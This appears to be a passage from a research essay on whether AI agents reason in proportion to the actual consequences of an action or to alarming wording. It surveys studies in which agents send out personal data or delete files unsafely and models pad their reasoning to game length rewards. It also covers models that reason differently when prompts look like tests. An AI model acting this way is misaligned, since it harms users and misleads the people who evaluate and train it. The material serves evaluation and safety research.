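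The average combines opposite errors. A doctor's duty to be open about a mistake applies whether the harm is large or small, but Llama 3.1 70B followed it in 100% of high-stakes answers and 8.8% of low-stakes ones. On medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. In both cases, the models disclosed more as the harm grew, which is right for the duty of openness but wrong for confidentiality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi measured actions rather than reasoning length, but their design is worth copying because it keeps the right answer constant while the stakes change. When they changed just the wording, by naming the profession instead of leaving the model to infer it, the score changed by only one point.

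The closest match to an agent's steps is Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*. They started from 157 recorded agent runs that contained an unintended risk, cut each run off at a decision point, and asked 20 models for the next thought and action. They then edited the runs along one of six lines:

- how harmful the action's output is
- how many people or things it reaches
- how vulnerable the target is
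- how much else depends on it
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect
- whether anyone can undo it

A panel of models kept an edit only if it changed the intended property and left the others unchanged. The final set had 1,249 items.

Removing the chance of review had the largest effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely on the original run, 45 became unsafe, compared with 14 of 78 for edits that widened the action's reach. In one example, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent the same data once the user had approved sharing in advance and gone offline. The stakes rose because nobody could now stop the email, but the wording became more reassuring because advance approval also reads as permission. A model that responds to wording rather than consequences would therefore be expected to act less cautiously.

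Other edits make the wording more alarming and the consequence more serious at the same time. In one run, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight while a video editor is running, and the edited version replaces the editor with an intensive-care monitor. If the model holds back, it may have understood that a patient depends on the machine, or it may have reacted to the words "intensive care". Two more versions would separate these explanations, one with a monitor that belongs to a training simulator and one with a process that has a dull name but sends data to a patient's alarm.

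Shang and colleagues also wrote scenarios that obscure the risk, which are similar to cases where plain words describe a serious consequence. The leading models acted unsafely on 9–32% of these scenarios, less often than on the original runs, while other general-purpose open models acted unsafely on 68–82%. This suggests that the leading models don't depend entirely on obvious danger words, although obscuring a risk is not quite the same as describing it plainly.

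### Framing that leaves the stakes alone

Some experiments change only the wording, so any effect on reasoning comes from the wording. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematics questions with instructions that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. The model's hidden reasoning was about 546 characters (roughly 140 tokens) longer when the instructions praised caution, at both its medium and high reasoning settings.

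The extra reasoning did little for accuracy. At the medium setting, the model got 62.5% right under both instructions. At the high setting, it got 19 of 24 right under the cautious instruction and 16 of 24 under the confident one, a gap that could easily be chance. Confident wrong answers fell from eight to four, though these numbers are also small. These results come from one model, and the consequence of an error never changed.

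In the same study, prompts written like an exam lengthened the hidden reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters, compared with casual requests for the same answer. An agent that recognises the four-version test as a test may reason more than it does in real use, so the scenarios should look like ordinary tasks, without a rubric or a request to be careful.

More reasoning does not reliably correct for misleading wording either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested several models with manipulations that trigger cognitive biases and compared the size of the bias with the number of tokens the models used. No model became reliably less susceptible as it reasoned more. DeepSeek-R1 used about 700 to 2,800 tokens and Qwen3 about 500 to 3,400, and neither showed a detectable trend in bias. An agent that overreacts to "force-delete" may therefore keep overreacting even if it reasons longer.

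Researchers have also changed the cautiousness of a model from the inside. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, recorded the internal activity of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. They subtracted one average from the other to get a "high-stakes direction", then added multiples of it while the model answered:

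$$\mathbf{v} = E[\mathbf{h}_{\text{high}}] - E[\mathbf{h}_{\text{low}}], \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is the activity in a middle layer, and α sets the strength. Adding the direction made answers to low-stakes prompts more hesitant, with more words such as "carefully", and subtracting it made answers to high-stakes prompts more direct.

One of the paper's examples shows why this is a poor sign of attention to consequences. When asked whether to take a 20-minute walk or stretch, the altered model gave cautious but unrelated advice, telling the user to consider long-term financial goals before buying a laptop. The direction probably captures some of the high-stakes prompts' topics and vocabulary as well as their stakes. The paper did not measure reasoning length, so it is unknown whether the same change would also make a model think longer.

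The same doubt applies to probes that detect high stakes from internal activity. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes for Llama-3.3-70B that reuse the activations the model already produces when it answers a user. A probe computes

$$p = \sigma\big(f_\theta(A)\big)$$

where *A* holds one row of activations per token, *f* has learned parameters θ, and σ turns the result into a probability. The versions of the probe differ in how they combine the tokens. One averages over a sliding window and takes the highest average, so a single alarming phrase could be enough to set it off. A probe learns whatever separates the two classes in its training examples. If the high-stakes examples contain more words such as "emergency", vocabulary alone may be enough for a good score. A probe should therefore pass the four-version test before a developer uses it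 as a deliberation trigger, with the probability *p* in place of the token count.

### Talk of risk before the same action

Researchers can also mistake an agent's reasoning for a response to the stakes because it is long or mentions danger. If the agent would have taken the same action anyway, the reasoning made no difference. Earlier experiments showed that models often settle on an action before they finish reasoning.

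*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares what models know about risks with what they do. It uses 328 recorded runs in which an agent did something risky in a simulated environment. In one, which closely matches the disk-space run, the agent deletes files from a user's nearly full disk without checking whether they matter. The paper turns each run into three tests: models judge whether a short description of the action is risky, judge the full record, and continue the run themselves from just before the risky action.

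| Test | Share of cases passed |
|---|---|
| Judge a short description | Over 98% |
| Judge the full record | 60.3–88.4% |
| Act safely when continuing the run | 4.8–25.6% |

The drop from the first row to the last is large, but the design exaggerates it. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would pass the first two tests every time. The researchers also chose the runs because agents had already misbehaved in them, and they counted an action as a pass only if it got the highest safety score. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are also old. DeepSeek-R1 passed the last test in 15.6% of cases despite its long reasoning.

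Putting safety guidelines in the prompt changed the actions a great deal, and DeepSeek-R1 passed 69.2% of the execution cases with them. The pass rate rose to 78.1% when an added step rewrote the run as a short description and a second copy of the model then reviewed each proposed action. Because the tests contain no harmless cases, the results don't distinguish care about consequences from reluctance to act. Testing harmless versions of the same steps would make it possible to tell which the guidelines produced.

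Newer models still show a gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it, though a smaller one. Shang and colleagues scored a model's reasoning separately from its action, on a scale from no recognition of the risk to an explicit prediction of harm. Leading models generally acted more safely when they assessed the risk in their reasoning. But on requests that nobody could carry out safely, Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time when it had predicted the harm in its reasoning. The reasoning scores are less reliable than the action scores, because the three human annotators agreed only moderately on them (alpha of 0.51, compared with 0.76 for action safety).

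Length is misleading in a similar way. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* compared effort levels on the same tasks. Of the tokens added between high and maximum effort, 81% went to tasks whose outcome did not change, and 12% went to tasks that failed at high effort but succeeded at maximum effort. Between low and high effort, the corresponding figures were 69% and 27%.

Reasoning about risk may change nothing in one run but catch a mistake in another, so a single run can't show that it was useless. Researchers can replay the step with the relevant fact changed so that going ahead would be wrong. If the agent writes the same worried paragraph and runs the command in both versions, its stated concern isn't affecting its decision.

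### What happens when the measure becomes a reward

A developer who finds that an agent reasons too little at dangerous steps may want to use reinforcement learning to make it reason more there. But if the reward includes reasoning length, the model can increase its reward with any text, and filler is usually easier to produce than useful reasoning.

Researchers who rewarded length have repeatedly seen models pad their reasoning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) rewarded a model for the length of its reasoning as well as for its answer. After enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was considering fewer approaches. A penalty for repeated phrases reduced the problem, and worked best when it applied to the repeated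 tokens rather than to the whole response.

In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a model that answers questions about charts sometimes padded its answers with blank lines or repetition to reach the rewarded length. This usually began early in training and could cause a collapse from which training never recovered. The remedy was to give half the reward at 100 tokens and the rest above a higher threshold, so that the model lengthened its answers gradually.

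Rewarding signs of good reasoning instead of length has a similar problem. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried a reward for the number of reasoning actions in a solution, and capped the count at 20 to keep the model from learning to just produce the right keywords. A reward for mentioning risk before a deletion would be just as easy to satisfy with keywords.

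Training can also reward length unintentionally. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models that score individual reasoning steps give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. The survey also describes "stalling tokens", which are repetitive thoughts or useless self-corrections that models may produce when rewarded for accurate and consistent reasoning.

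A model rewarded for length can still learn to repeat itself less. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward based only on format and length, not on correct answers. Repetition was high at first, fell after 15 training steps and stayed low, as it did for a model trained on correct answers, and performance on the problems improved. But the check looked for long repeated passages, so it would miss padding that repeats a point in different words.

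Rewarding the correlation between severity and reasoning length keeps the agent from gaining by padding every step equally, but the agent can still raise the correlation by reasoning less at harmless steps. Suppose the disk-space agent cuts its reasoning on the plan from 900 to 50 tokens, on the clean-up script from 1,400 to 140 and on the cache deletion from 700 to 110, and leaves every other step alone. The rank correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.90, so the agent gets a much higher reward without reasoning any longer about the backups. With the exponential error curve from before, the expected loss rises slightly, from 12.7 to 12.8 hours.

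The agent could also move the backup deletion into the clean-up script, which already gets long reasoning, so the deletion would have a high token count. And if the severity labels came from a rule or model that reacts to alarming words, the reward would directly train the agent to do the same.

Scoring the result under a fixed token budget removes these incentives. The reward for a run becomes the negative of its losses, with a limit *B* on total tokens:

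$$r = -\sum_i w_i\,e_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_i \le B$$

Here *e* is 1 if the agent gets the step wrong and 0 otherwise. Two thousand tokens of filler before the backup deletion now get no credit and leave fewer tokens for steps where reasoning would prevent a mistake. Long reasoning about the word "delete" gets credit only if it changes what the agent deletes. The budget should also count tokens in tool calls and messages, because the agent could otherwise reason there without using any of its budget.

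This reward gives a weak signal about rare, serious mistakes, as does any score that counts only the mistakes that occur. If the agent gets the backup deletion wrong 5% of the time, the loss at that step has a standard deviation of about 22 hours from run to run, which would hide the 4 hours that better reasoning saves on average. Training on ordinary work would also seldom include an irreversible call.

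Developers can train agents in simulated environments with more dangerous steps, but those environments may reintroduce the cues. If every simulated folder called "production" holds irreplaceable data, an agent can minimise its losses by reacting to the name. Outcome rewards discourage that shortcut only if the simulation also contains harmless steps with alarming names and serious steps with plain ones. Developers should keep some cues out of training entirely, so that researchers can use them to test whether the agent learned to recognise consequences or only a list of words.

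An outcome reward can also make reasoning disappear. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), models rewarded only for the right label soon stopped improving. Their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some were nearly empty. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the model's responses became much longer late in training while its reward fell, then shrank to nine tokens while the reward recovered.

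The nine-token answers received about the same reward as the earlier, longer ones, so the reasoning may have contributed little on that task. An agent trained mostly on harmless steps could also learn to reason less, even at the few steps where reasoning matters. A reward based on results would reflect this change only when a serious mistake happened during training.
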